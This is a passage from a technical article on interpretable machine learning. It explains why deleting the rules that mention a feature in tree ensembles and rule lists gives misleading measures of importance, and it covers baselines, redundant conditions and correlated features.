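*p*_after(*k*) = *p*(*k*) × (1 − *u*(*F* | *k*)) ÷ (1 − *u*(*F*)).

A class gains share exactly when its rules use *F* less often than the rules as a whole do. Substituting this into the definition of *D* gives

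*D* = ½ Σ *p*(*k*) × |*u*(*F* | *k*) − *u*(*F*)| ÷ (1 − *u*(*F*)).

So *D* measures how unevenly the classes use *F*. It is zero whenever all classes use *F* at the same rate, even if that rate is 95 per cent.

For another feature *G*, let *u*(*F*, *G*) be the share of rules that use both. Then

*u*_after(*G*) = (*u*(*G*) − *u*(*F*, *G*)) ÷ (1 − *u*(*F*)).

The usage of *G* rises exactly when *u*(*F*, *G*) is smaller than *u*(*F*) × *u*(*G*), which means the two features share rules less often than they would if they were independent. Deleting *F*'s rules therefore makes features that tend to appear in place of *F* more common and those that tend to appear with it rarer.

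The right-hand sides of these formulas contain only counts from the full rule set. An analyst who has those counts can calculate both comparisons without deleting any rules, so deletion adds no information about predictions. It may still be a convenient way to display the remaining rules.

### A decisive feature that leaves the class distribution unchanged

Length can make an unimportant feature look important, and it is just as easy to construct a case where an important feature looks unimportant. Suppose a forest has 100 trees with one split each. Sixty trees test feature A, which always equals the label, and forty test feature B, which is unrelated to the label. Half of all cases are yes and half are no. Each tree gives one rule that predicts yes and one that predicts no, and all forty B trees predict yes for the same value of B.

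The full forest is always right, because the sixty A trees outvote the other forty. Deleting the A rules leaves forty yes rules and forty no rules, so the forest predicts at random.

| | All rules | A rules deleted | B rules deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Share that predict yes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 50% | 100% |

*D* is zero for both A, which provides all the forest's predictive power, and B, which provides none. (If B were a correlated copy of A, the forest would keep much of its accuracy without the A rules.) Usage ranks the two correctly, at 60 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, but 40 per cent is high for a useless feature.

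An irrelevant feature can enter a forest because each split considers only a random subset of the features. With twelve features, one of them relevant, and three considered at each split, the relevant one is missing from three quarters of the splits. At those splits, splitting on an irrelevant feature can still improve the fit. *A Robust Hypothesis Test for Tree Ensemble Pruning* (2023) proves, for one family of tree ensembles, that even an uninformative feature has a gain above zero, where gain is the improvement in fit used to choose the split.

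Irrelevant features do not enter a model at equal rates. In *Variable selection for BART*, Bleich, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) generated 250 cases with 40 features, all unrelated to the outcome, and fitted BART, a model that adds up many small trees. If the model chose evenly among the features, each would account for 2.5 per cent of the splits. Over 12,000 samples of the model, some stayed well above that figure and others well below it. They suspected that BART was fitting chance associations in the data, or that the fitting procedure was getting stuck. Either way, a feature that carries no information about the outcome could look prominent in a table of counts.

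*Approximate False Positive Rate Control in Selection Frequency for Random Forest* (Konukoglu and Ganz, 2014) cites earlier work that found the standard importance measures for forests, including the number of splits on a feature, biased towards continuous features and features with many categories. Such features can be split in more places, so one of those splits is more likely to fit the training data well by luck.

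### Root splits and gaps in coverage

A tree with three full levels of tests has seven splits and eight rules. The root split appears in all eight rules, each second-level split in four, and each third-level split in two. The selection frequency that Konukoglu and Ganz study counts each split once, whereas rule usage gives the root four times the weight of a third-level split. That weighting is defensible because the root test applies to every case, but deleting the root feature's rules also removes the other six splits.

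When *F* is lower in the tree, deleting its rules leaves only part of the tree. For example, if the root tests savings and only the branch for high savings tests income, deleting the income rules leaves only the rules for applicants with low savings, so the tree no longer votes on applicants with high savings.

Weiss and Indurkhya note in *Rule-based Machine Learning Methods for Functional Prediction* that deleting a rule often creates a gap in coverage. Their learning method therefore follows deletion with repair. It repeatedly replaces the single condition whose replacement most reduces the error, until no replacement helps. Rule ablation has no such step, so some of the damage may come from the lack of repair rather than the loss of the feature.

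For the lender with six rules, income, savings and age can each be favourable or unfavourable, which makes eight kinds of applicant. Deleting the rules that use income leaves two rules, which cover four of the eight kinds. If the lender adds a default class of "refuse", the two kinds of applicant with high income and exactly one other favourable feature no longer get a loan. If the default is "grant", two kinds who used to be refused now get a loan. *D*, computed from the remaining rules, is zero in both cases.

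Haddouchi and Berrado's artificial data have three features, V1, V2 and V3. V1 and V2 each have four values, numbered 1 to 4 here, and the class is yes when both numbers are odd or both are even. V3 records only whether both numbers are above 2, and it adds nothing to the prediction. RPART, a standard tree program, classified the data without error and produced 16 rules in the version they print, eight for each class. Fourteen of the 16 use V3. Deleting them leaves one rule for each class, so the split between classes stays even, but these two rules cover only two of the sixteen combinations of V1 and V2. Deleting V3's rules therefore removes most of the model, although Forest-ORE found four rules that classify the same data perfectly without using V3.

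A default class handles cases left without a rule badly, at least in Haddouchi and Berrado's results. Across 36 benchmark data sets, the rules that Forest-ORE selected covered about 95 per cent of the test cases and agreed with the original forest on 95 per cent of those. On the uncovered cases, where a default class made the prediction, agreement was only about 55 per cent. Forest-ORE deliberately allows a few hard cases to go uncovered, so agreement may be higher when the gaps come from deleting rules, since those gaps can include easy cases.

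In a large forest, deleting the rules that use feature *F* is more likely to leave a case with few votes than with none. Suppose each of 100 trees independently has a one-in-five chance of keeping a rule that covers a given case. The case then keeps 20 votes on average, and the chance that it keeps none is about two in ten billion. Real trees are not independent, since similar trees will lose the same cases, but an analyst should still count the remaining votes, because every case can match some rule even when most of the trees no longer vote.

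### Votes that change

Suppose five rules apply to an applicant. Three use *F* and predict yes, and the other two do not use *F* and predict no. The full set predicts yes by three votes to two. Deleting *F*'s rules changes the prediction to no, by two votes to none, even though the two remaining rules have not changed.

Deleting the rules with *F* flips the prediction when the net vote of the other rules, yes votes minus no votes, has the opposite sign from the total. If the rules with *F* contribute +3 and the others −2, the total is +1, and the deletion leaves −2. The effect therefore depends on how *F*'s rules divide on the case in question. Deleting three applicable rules that agree can flip a close vote, while deleting forty that split twenty to twenty leaves the total unchanged.

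Majority voting also hides the effect of small deletions. Suppose an analyst deletes the rules of the A trees, one tree at a time, from the forest with features A and B. The first 19 deletions change no predictions, because the 41 remaining A trees still outvote the 40 B trees. The twentieth produces ties wherever A and B disagree. After the twenty-first, the forest always follows B and its accuracy is 50 per cent. An analyst who stopped at 19 trees would have deleted 38 rules that use the only informative feature and seen no loss of accuracy. The same caution applies to the vessel forest, whose accuracy barely changed when Andrienko and colleagues deleted 612 of its rules.

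Removing duplicate rules also changes the vote. Sixty trees contribute the same two A rules and forty contribute the same two B rules, so the forest's 200 rules reduce to four distinct ones. Each feature now has a usage of one half, and the vote is tied whenever A and B disagree, which happens in half of the cases. If a coin toss breaks the ties, accuracy falls from 100 to 75 per cent before anyone deletes a feature. The duplicates acted as the weights of the vote, which one of the experts found missing from RuleSense. An analyst can keep these weights by storing a count with each distinct rule and giving the rule that many votes.

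Exact duplicates are probably less common in forests with continuous features, such as the vessel forest, because two trees seldom choose the same threshold.

### When one rule settles the matter

Some rule sets don't use voting to reach a prediction. *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) examines CFIRE, a program that fits surrogate rules to another model. When rules for different classes apply to the same case, CFIRE follows the one that was most accurate on the cases used to extract the rules.

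If one of the two rules without *F* is the most accurate of the five that apply to the earlier applicant, CFIRE's method predicts no both before and after the deletion. Under majority voting, the same deletion flips the prediction. An analyst therefore can't determine an ablation's effect on predictions from the list of rules alone, and must also know how the model resolves conflicts between rules.

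Disagreements between rules can be common. Müller and colleagues measured how often a test case matched rules for more than one class. The average ranged from about 2 per cent to about 88 per cent of cases, depending on the data set and the explanation method that supplied CFIRE's input.

Müller and colleagues also counted each rule's wins, the cases in which CFIRE followed that rule. Deleting the rules that never won reduced the number of rules by 5 to 16 per cent on average, depending on the explanation method, and did not change performance on the reference cases. When they also deleted rules with few wins, allowing accuracy to fall by up to 5 per cent, the rule sets shrank by 31 to 45 per cent. The average loss on new cases was below 0.1 per cent.

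Each of those rules counts fully in the class distribution and in feature usage, even though it decides few or no cases. A feature *F* could appear in a third of the rules in such a set without any of those rules deciding a case. An analyst can check by counting the cases decided by rules that use *F*. This count is an upper limit on the number of predictions that deleting those rules would change, because the next most accurate rule may predict the same class.

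Rules that never win can all be deleted together without changing the predictions because of how CFIRE chooses a rule. Another rule wins each time, and the deletion leaves every winner in place. Majority voting gives no such guarantee. In the forest of one-split trees, deleting any one A tree leaves the predictions unchanged, but deleting all sixty changes them.

### Order in a rule list

In the sports example, deleting a rule from a list gave a later rule new cases to decide. This can reverse decisions, as it does in the following list:

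- if savings are high, grant;
- otherwise, if income is low, refuse;
- otherwise, grant.

Deleting the savings rule leaves "if income is low, refuse; otherwise, grant". The income rule used to apply only to applicants with low savings, and now it also applies to those with high savings. An applicant with high savings and low income gets a loan under the full list but not under the shorter one.

Haddouchi and Berrado point out that a rule in a list has unstated conditions, which are the negations of all the rules above it. When these are written out, the lender's list becomes three unordered rules: grant if savings are high; refuse if savings are low and income is low; grant if savings are low and income is high. Savings appear in all three of these rules but in only one line of the list. The two versions make the same decision for every applicant, yet deleting the rules that mention savings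 removes one line from the list and all three of the unordered rules.

The learning procedure can make the effect worse. In Weiss and Indurkhya's method, the program removes the cases a new rule covers before it searches for the next rule. It therefore selects later rules using only the remaining cases. If an earlier rule is deleted, later rules then apply to cases that played no part in their selection.

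The artificial data with V1, V2 and V3 show how serious this can be. SBRL, a program that learns rule lists, produced a list that begins with four rules predicting yes, one for each combination of odd V1 and odd V2. It continues: if V2 is 1, no; if V2 is 3, no; if V1 is 4, yes; if V1 is 2, yes; otherwise, no. Haddouchi and Berrado report perfect accuracy for SBRL on these data. Any case that reaches the rule for V1 = 4 must have an even V2, so yes is the right answer.

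Deleting the six rules that mention V2 leaves "if V1 is 4, yes; if V1 is 2, yes; otherwise, no". The rule for V1 = 4 now also applies to cases with an odd V2 and misclassifies all of them. Accuracy falls to about one half, since V1 alone carries almost no information about the class. The share of lines that predict yes, counting the default, is six out of nine before the deletion and two out of three after it, so *D* is again zero. Without the default line, the share goes from six out of eight to two out of two, and *D* is 0.25. *D* therefore depends on whether the default line is counted, which does not affect the model's predictions.

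### Baselines for a rule ablation

These calculations suggest comparing each rule ablation with a baseline. The deletion-based baselines below come from this arithmetic, not from a published procedure for rule ablation.

The most direct baseline is a random deletion matched for length. The analyst counts how many rules of each length the ablation removes, deletes the same numbers at random from the full set, and repeats the deletion perhaps a thousand times. The results show how much *D*, usage, coverage and accuracy change when rules of those lengths are removed without regard to the feature. For the lender with 200 rules, the matched deletions remove about 17 short rules and 50 long ones, as the ablation does. They produce the same rise to 62.5 per cent, so the rise is not evidence that the feature plays a particular role.

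In the forest with features A and B, all rules have one condition, so the baseline deletes any 120 of the 200 rules. Enough A rules usually remain to win the vote, and accuracy averages about 97 per cent. Deleting the A rules instead lowers accuracy to 50 per cent. Comparing predictions therefore shows that A matters, which the class distribution did not show at all.

If nearly all long rules use *F*, a random deletion matched for length has to remove mostly the same rules as the ablation, so the two results will be similar whatever the role of *F*. Random deletion also thins out every tree a little, whereas an ablation removes some trees completely. A second baseline avoids this problem by repeating the ablation for every feature to see where *F* falls among the results. A group of features can be compared with other groups of the same size. With twelve features there are 924 groups of six,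 few enough for a computer to try them all.

Usage needs its own baseline, since even useless features appear in rules. *bartMachine* (2013), which presents a program for fitting BART models, describes a way to get one. The analyst shuffles the outcomes among the cases so that no feature is really related to them, then rebuilds the model and records each feature's share of the splits. After many repetitions, the analyst can check whether a feature's share in the real model exceeds, say, 95 per cent of its own shares in the shuffled ones. A stricter version compares it with the largest share any feature reached in each shuffle. For rule ablation, one would record each feature's share of rules instead of splits, because counting rules gives more weight to splits near the root.

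Rebuilding a forest hundreds of times is slow. Konukoglu and Ganz offer a faster alternative, an approximate formula for the probability that a forest selects an irrelevant feature a given number of times. In their simulations, it kept false positives close to the intended rate, even with correlated features. The formula applies to splits, so it would have to be adapted to rules.

With either kind of baseline, an analyst still needs to check what the remaining rules do. When labelled cases are available, the analyst should report the rule counts alongside the share of cases that match no rule, the typical number of votes left, the share of predictions that change, and the accuracy before and after deletion. The report should also give the default class and the method for settling disagreements between rules, since either can change the result.

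### The 784 rules without time

In the Covid-19 forest, 784 of the 4,097 rules, or 19.1 per cent, did not use time. The forest had twelve features, of which five concerned incidence, six concerned mobility and one was time. If each rule draws its features evenly from these twelve, as the survival formula assumes, the average rule would have to use 9.7 features for only 19.1 per cent of the rules to survive the removal of time.

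The rules can't be that long, since most use only one or two of the mobility features. Even if every rule used time and all five incidence features, and the remaining rules used as many mobility features as the reported figures allow, the mean would be about 9.4 features per rule. With a more plausible six, about 2,050 rules would survive instead of 784. Time therefore appears in more rules than the average feature does, and rule length does not explain why. Time may have been especially informative, but part of the excess may also come from the bias towards features with many possible splits, since time could take hundreds of values and the incidence and mobility features seem to have had only a few levels each.

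The presence of mobility features in 97.5 per cent of the rules is no sign of a special role, since any six of the twelve features could be expected to appear about as often. Under the same assumption that rules draw evenly from the twelve features, the chance that a rule with four features includes none of the six mobility features is 15/495, or 3 per cent, compared with an observed share of 2.5 per cent. With six features per rule, the chance drops to about one in a thousand, and mobility would be missing from more rules than expected.

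None of this explains why the mobility patterns are more distinct among the 784 remaining rules. Those rules are probably shorter than the deleted ones, and shorter rules may combine mobility with fewer other conditions. Deleting 3,313 random rules of matching lengths instead, and redrawing the heatmaps from the rest, would show whether the patterns become just as distinct when rules are chosen without regard to time.

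## What logical analysis shows about unneeded conditions

Rule ablation deletes every rule that mentions a feature, whether or not the rule needs that feature. Rules that come from trees often include conditions that make no difference to the prediction. A random deletion matched for length doesn't correct for this, because it also takes each rule as written.

### One function, two sets of rules

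Take a model that predicts yes if A or B holds, and no otherwise. A tree that tests A first gives three rules:

- if A, yes;
- if not A and B, yes;
- if not A and not B, no.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, use this tree to show that a rule can include an unnecessary condition. The second rule would be just as correct without "not A", because the answer is yes whenever B holds. But A appears in all three rules and B in only two. Deleting the rules that use A leaves no rules, as it would for any root feature, while deleting those that use B leaves "if A, yes". A tree that tests B first makes the same predictions but swaps these results for A and B.

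The same function can be written as a short rule list: "if A, yes; if B, yes; otherwise no". Deleting either feature's rule makes this list wrong for one of the four combinations of A and B. If the tree's rules also default to "no", deleting those that use B makes the model wrong for one combination, but deleting those that use A makes it wrong for three. The result of a rule ablation therefore depends on how the function is written, even when the original predictions are identical.

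The tree needs the extra condition whichever algorithm learns it, because its rules cannot overlap. "If A, yes" and "if B, yes" both cover the case where A and B hold, so one of them has to exclude that case. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) extends the example to *m* yes-or-no features, with the answer yes if at least one of them holds. It proves that every tree that computes this function correctly has a path with *m* conditions, only one of which is needed. With ten features, such a tree gives eleven rules. The first feature tested appears in all eleven and the last in two, although all ten have the same role in the function.

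### A test for unneeded conditions

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of conditions that guarantees a prediction. Take a path with conditions *C* that leads to class *k*. A subset *S* of *C* guarantees the prediction if

for every possible case *x*: if *x* satisfies all the conditions in *S*, the model assigns *x* to class *k*.

A set of features *S* is an abductive explanation if it guarantees the prediction and no smaller subset of *S* does. It need not be the shortest set that guarantees the prediction. For example, one path in a decision tree for census data has two abductive explanations, one with five features and the other with six. A feature that is needed in one explanation can therefore be unneeded in another.

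Izza and colleagues find an abductive explanation for a tree path as follows:

1. Pick a feature on the path and drop all the path's conditions on it.
2. Start at the root and follow every branch that the remaining conditions allow. Where a node tests a feature that no longer has a condition, follow all its branches.
3. If this reaches a leaf with another class, put the conditions back. If not, leave them out.
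4. Go on to the next feature, without restoring the conditions already left out.

One pass through the features is enough, because a condition that is needed for the prediction while many others are in place is still needed after some of the others are removed.

The lender's tree has the rule "if income is high, savings are low and age is over 30, grant". Without the condition on savings, every leaf that can be reached still grants the loan, so that condition can be removed. Without the condition on income, the rule would also cover applicants with low income and low savings, whom the tree refuses, so that condition is needed. The shortened rule is "if income is high and age is over 30, grant", which is one of the six in the lender's rule set. Applying the test to the tree's other five paths produces the other five rules in that set. Income and savings, which appeared in every rule of the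 tree, now appear in four rules each, the same as age.

The test also finds unneeded conditions in optimal sparse trees, which a program has optimised to be small and accurate. Izza and colleagues examine one for tic-tac-toe, whose five features record whether there is an x in the centre and in each corner. One of its paths requires an x at the bottom right and the top right, and no x in the other three squares. The two x's alone guarantee the prediction, so the other three features on the path are redundant.

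Six of the tree's eight paths contain something unneeded. Dropping those conditions makes two of the rules identical, which leaves seven distinct rules.

| Square | Tree's 8 rules that use it | Shortened 7 rules that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 8 | 3 |
| Top left | 7 | 3 |
| Bottom left | 6 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 3 |
| Top right | 4 | 3 |

All the differences in usage came from how the tree arranged its tests. But the equal counts in the last column don't mean that the squares have equal influence. An x in the centre settles the prediction by itself, while an x in a corner does so only together with another. Removing unneeded conditions corrects one fault in the counts but doesn't make them a measure of influence.

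### How often trees contain them

Izza and colleagues trained decision trees on 67 public data sets with two programs. One, from the company Interpretable AI, is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to six levels of tests. The other, ITI, tends to grow deeper trees. Izza and colleagues call a path redundant if it contains at least one feature that the prediction does not need.

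| | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant paths, average | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Share of input combinations on redundant paths, average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| The same share in the most affected tree | 89% | 98% |

Individual trees vary widely around these averages. With Interpretable AI, 86 per cent of the paths were redundant in a tree for evaluating cars, but none were in a tree for recognising handwritten digits. The second and third rows count every combination of input values equally, so they don't measure the share of real cases that would follow a redundant path.

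In four optimal sparse trees from earlier publications, between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths were redundant. Izza and colleagues also list 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other papers, each with at least one redundant path. They write that most such examples have redundant paths, so the list may leave out trees that have none.

The most extreme paths come from ITI's deep trees. One path in a tree for thyroid data has length 40, but its abductive explanations contain only five or six features. Part of that gap probably arises because ITI often tests the same feature several times on one path, while an explanation includes it only once.

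These figures mean that rule ablation often removes rules that mention a feature but do not need it. An analyst can correct for this quickly by removing the unneeded conditions. This took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI's trees, which took an average of 70 seconds to train.

In a random forest, the test applies to one tree at a time, so it can show that a tree does not need a condition to cast its vote, but not whether the forest as a whole needs it. Izza and colleagues note that finding such explanations is computationally hard for several other kinds of model. An analyst could still run the test on every tree in a forest before counting features. For the Covid-19 forest, this would show how many of the 3,313 rules that mention time need it within their own trees.

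### Dropping conditions instead of rules

Rule ablation deletes the whole rule "if not A and B, yes" because it mentions A, even though that mention is unneeded. Condition removal would delete only "not A" and keep "if B, yes". This removes less of the model than rule ablation does, but it changes what the remaining rules cover.

Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification*, remove rule conditions to make predictions when some features are unknown, for example because a doctor has not yet ordered every test. They drop all conditions on the unknown features and delete any rule left with no conditions. They recalculate each remaining rule's confidence, which is the share of the training cases it covers that belong to the class it predicts. When several rules apply to a case, the one with the highest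 confidence usually determines the prediction.

The confidence has to be recalculated because a rule that has lost conditions is usually broader, and the new cases it covers may belong to another class. Removing the income conditions from the lender's six-rule set gives:

- grant if savings are high;
- grant if age is over 30;
- grant if savings are high and age is over 30;
- refuse if savings are low;
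- refuse if age is 30 or under;
- refuse if savings are low and age is 30 or under.

A 25-year-old applicant with high savings now satisfies both a granting rule and a refusing rule, which was impossible in the original set. Recalculating the rules' confidence may not resolve the conflict. For example, if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, "grant if savings are high" and "refuse if age is 30 or under" are each right three quarters of the time.

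These conflicts arise for exactly those applicants whose result depended on income. An applicant of 40 with high savings gets the loan whatever their income, and now satisfies three granting rules and no refusing ones. Conflicts identify the cases that depend on the removed feature in any rule set that covers every case and has no conflicts to begin with. A shortened rule applies to a case whenever some value of the removed feature would have made the original rule apply. Rules for two classes therefore apply together exactly when different values of that feature would lead to different predictions.

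The result of logical analysis, unlike that of a rule ablation, does not depend on how the function is written. Removing the conditions on A from the three tree rules for "A or B" gives "always yes", "if B, yes" and "if not B, no", which conflict when B does not hold. Removing the conditions on B produces a conflict when A does not hold. The two features therefore get the same result, even though the tree tests A first.

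This works only if the analyst keeps the rule "always yes". The procedure that Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues describe would delete that rule because it has no conditions left, which would remove the conflict over A but leave the one over B. That may be acceptable for their purpose, predicting from partial information. But when the purpose is to judge a feature's role, deleting the rule makes the result depend on the order of the tests again.

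Conditions that are unneeded under the logical test are safer to drop. The shortened rules still guarantee the tree's predictions, so rules from the same tree cannot conflict, but they can overlap. For example, a case where both A and B hold satisfies both "if A, yes" and "if B, yes". In a forest, this tree would then cast two votes unless the analyst limits each tree to one.

The effect of removing conditions is harder to interpret in a forest because rules from different trees already make conflicting predictions. A conflict after removal therefore no longer shows that the removed feature accounted for the difference in predictions.

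### How much error a condition prevents

The logical test gives a yes-or-no answer. Sirocchi and Verda (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*, use condition removal to calculate a degree of relevance. For a feature *F* in a rule *R*,

relevance(*F*, *R*) = (error(*R* without *F*) − error(*R*)) × covering(*R*).

Covering is the share of all cases in the rule's class that satisfy the rule. Error is the share of all cases outside that class that satisfy the rule. Deng's measure of error is different: it is the share of the cases a rule covers that the rule misclassifies. Relevance is never negative, because a broader rule cannot cover fewer cases outside its class.

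Suppose again that the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, and that the lender's decisions are the correct classes. The rule "grant if income is high and savings are high" covers two of the four kinds who should get a loan and none of the four who should be refused. Without the income condition, it also covers one of the four who should be refused, so the income condition has a relevance of (1/4 − 0) × 1/2 = 1/8. In the tree's rule "if income is high, savings are low and age is over 30, grant", the savings condition has a relevance of zero.

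Sirocchi and Verda combine the rules in a graph where each feature is a point. Two features have a strong link if both are relevant to the same rule and that rule has high covering and low error. Each feature also has a link to itself, so that rules using only that feature still count. A feature's importance is the sum of the strengths of its links.

Sirocchi and Verda tried the method on two clinical data sets. The first contains 768 medical profiles for detecting diabetes, each with eight features. They used four learning methods to produce one rule set each, and glucose was the most important feature in all four sets. Age ranked second or third. Body mass index and family history of diabetes also contributed in every set, mostly in combination with glucose. Some other features appeared in the rules but had weak links or none, and Sirocchi and Verda conclude that dropping them would hardly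 affect the predictions.

The second data set has 106 samples of breast tissue, each with nine electrical measurements, and each class has its own graph. Recognising fatty tissue took only one feature, the length of the spectral curve. Fibroadenoma and mastopathy, which are hard to tell apart even under a microscope, required nearly all nine. For connective tissue, one learning method used a single measurement and the other combined it with the length of the curve. A feature's importance in these graphs therefore still depends partly on which rules a method learns.

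The results agree with medical knowledge about diabetes, but this is a weak test of the method because glucose would probably come first under almost any measure. The 106 tissue samples are also few for drawing conclusions about individual classes. Verda works for Rulex, whose software produced some of the rule sets. In a more informative comparison on 15 public data sets, trees trained on the method's five highest-ranked features were about as accurate as trees trained on the top five from permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values reduces performance.

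A condition's relevance can differ from its logical necessity. A condition has zero relevance if it is logically necessary only because of a combination that never occurs in the data. A logically unneeded condition can still have a relevance above zero, because dropping it may extend a rule to cases that the model misclassifies.

### Combinations that cannot occur

An abductive explanation is defined over every possible case, and without further information the test treats all combinations of input values as possible. In the vessel data, however, the minimum speed can never exceed the median. Suppose a tree predicts forward movement if the minimum is 4 or more, and otherwise predicts anchoring if the median is below 3 and trawling if it is not. The path to anchoring requires a minimum below 4 and a median below 3, but the first condition is unnecessary in practice because the second implies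 it. The test still keeps the first condition, because it allows for a vessel with a minimum of 5 and a median of 2, which would reach the leaf for forward movement.

An analyst can add constraints that rule out such inputs. Izza and colleagues describe a version of their method that accepts these constraints and remains fast if they are if-then rules of a simple form. Constraints leave fewer cases to check, so an unneeded condition stays unneeded, and other conditions may become unneeded too. In this respect, the percentages for the 67 data sets are lower limits.

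Constraints can rule out only impossible combinations of feature values. High income with low savings may be rare among a lender's applicants, but it can occur, so conditions on both features may be logically necessary even where correlation in the data would let one replace the other.

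## What simulations show about correlated features

Income and savings tend to rise together, so a lender's decision tree can often use either with much the same result. As a program grows the trees, it chooses one feature at each split, though several may work almost equally well. That choice determines which rules a later ablation will delete.

Correlation can distort an ablation in four ways. Two correlated features may share the splits, so deleting either one's rules changes little. A single tree may split on only one of them, so the other appears to have no role. An irrelevant feature may enter the rules because it is correlated with a relevant one. And deleting one feature's rules also deletes any rules it shares with correlated features.

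Researchers have studied such effects mainly by simulation, generating data from a formula so that they know which features matter. The simulations described here measured importance scores or counted splits, not rules, so applying their results to rule ablation takes some extra reasoning.

### Features that share the splits

Suppose the labels yes and no are equally common, and a forest has 100 trees that each make a single split. Feature A always equals the label, and 80 trees split on it. The other 20 split on an irrelevant feature. If the data also contained an exact copy of A, the two would be equally useful, and about 40 trees would split on each. A's usage would drop from 80 to 40 per cent, although A is as informative as before. Deleting the rules for either A or its copy would leave about 40 trees that are always right. They would outvote the 20 that use the irrelevant feature, so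 the forest would still always be right. Deleting the rules for both would lower accuracy to 50 per cent.

The remaining copy cannot always compensate for the deleted feature. If 30 trees test A, 30 test the copy and 40 test the irrelevant feature, the full forest is always right. But deleting the rules of either A or the copy leaves 30 informative votes against 40 uninformative ones, and accuracy drops to 50 per cent. A and the copy therefore both look indispensable, although they carry the same information. Retraining without A would avoid this, because trees that had split on A could split on the copy instead.

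Bénard and colleagues applied SIRUS, a program that keeps the rules that occur most often in a forest, to real ozone data from Los Angeles. The most frequent rule predicts an ozone level of 7 or 19 depending on the temperature. The next rule uses a different measurement, the inversion base temperature, and predicts 7 for values below 189 and 18 otherwise. The two rules have frequencies of 0.29 and 0.17 in the forest and make almost the same predictions, which suggests that the two measurements play much the same role in the trees.

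When two interchangeable features share a rule, selecting rules by frequency can leave both features out, even though the forest relied on what they have in common. The least frequent rule on the ozone list has a frequency of 0.039. A rule with a frequency of 0.06 would make the list, but if two features split it evenly, each version would have a frequency of 0.03 and would probably be left out.

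### A feature hidden by another

Programs that grow decision trees are greedy: at each split they choose the feature that gives the best immediate improvement, and they do not revise that choice later. Suppose a program trains one tree on feature A and a second feature, a copy that agrees with A in 90 per cent of cases. The program splits on A and stops, because each branch then contains only one class. Ablating A deletes the whole tree, while ablating the copy deletes no rules. A tree that used only the copy would still be right in 90 per cent of cases, but an analyst might wrongly conclude from the ablation that the copy carries no information.

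If two features are about equally informative, chance differences in the training sample can decide which one is chosen for the root, and a new sample may reverse the choice. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, describe features that lose out in this way as "outplayed". A random forest can still use them, because the stronger feature may not be among the candidates at a given split.

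When two correlated features are continuous, one usually hides the other only partly. A split at an income of 30,000 sorts applicants into two broad groups, but income still varies within each. Savings can provide information about that variation, so the program may use savings further down.

Two relevant features can make each other look less useful. Suppose the outcome rises by 5 for each unit of one feature and falls by 5 for each unit of another, and the two have equal spread and a correlation of 0.9. When the first feature is one unit higher, the second is on average 0.9 units higher, so the outcome is on average only 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 higher. At the root of a tree, each feature looks a tenth as useful as it would if they were uncorrelated, and the tree can choose a much weaker feature over both. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*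 (2025) notes that tree-based methods understate the importance of correlated features when the coefficients and the correlations have opposite signs, as they do here.

### A feature that stands in for another

The random choice that lets an outplayed feature into a forest also lets in features with no role of their own. Suppose the program considers *m* of the *p* features at each split, and one of the *p* is an irrelevant proxy for a relevant feature. The program offers the proxy with probability *m*/*p*. If it does, each of the other *p* − 1 features has the same chance of filling one of the remaining *m* − 1 places, so the relevant feature misses out with probability (*p* − *m*)/(*p* − 1). The chance that the program offers the proxy without the relevant feature is therefore

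*m*(*p* − *m*) ÷ (*p*(*p* − 1)).

| Features considered at each split, out of 12 | Proxy without the relevant feature | Both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 0% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 4.5% |
| 8 | 24.2% | 42.4% |
| 12 | 0% | 100% |

Suppose the other ten features are pure noise and *m* is 3. The program splits the root on the relevant feature whenever that feature is among the candidates, which happens in 25 per cent of trees. It uses the proxy when the proxy is a candidate and the relevant feature is not, in about 20 per cent of trees. It uses each noise feature in about 5.5 per cent. The irrelevant proxy therefore appears at the root almost as often as the relevant feature, and nearly four times as often as any other irrelevant feature.

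*Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) reports a result consistent with this mechanism. LOCO ("leave one covariate out") scores a feature by how much worse a model becomes without it. The method works on random subsets of the features and gradually samples promising ones more often. When only one feature was relevant, a noise feature correlated with it behaved like a weak signal. At a correlation of 0.7, the noise feature's sampling probability started near the selection threshold, then dropped below it after the relevant feature's probability had risen to 0.8. By then, most subsets included the relevant feature, so the noise feature was less useful as a proxy. This result concerns importance scores, but features compete in the same way when a tree chooses its splits.

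The program can choose a proxy over a relevant feature even when it considers every feature. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two relevant features with equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, and a noise feature has a correlation of 0.85 with each of them. A one-unit increase in either relevant feature goes with an average rise of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 in the outcome. For the noise feature, the rise is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.7, so a greedy tree will tend to split first on the noise feature, which is the best single summary of the two relevant features. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) treats designs like this, with relevant features moderately correlated with one another and highly correlated with the same noise feature, as among the more difficult cases for its simulated forests.

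### Rules that mention both partners

Deleting the rules that use *F* also deletes a share *u*(*F*, *G*) ÷ *u*(*G*) of the rules that use *G*. On the ozone list, five of the eleven rules use temperature and three use inversion base temperature, including one that uses both. Deleting the temperature rules therefore removes a third of the rules for inversion base temperature. The usage of inversion base temperature still rises, from 3/11 to 2/6, because the full list loses a larger share of its rules (5/11).

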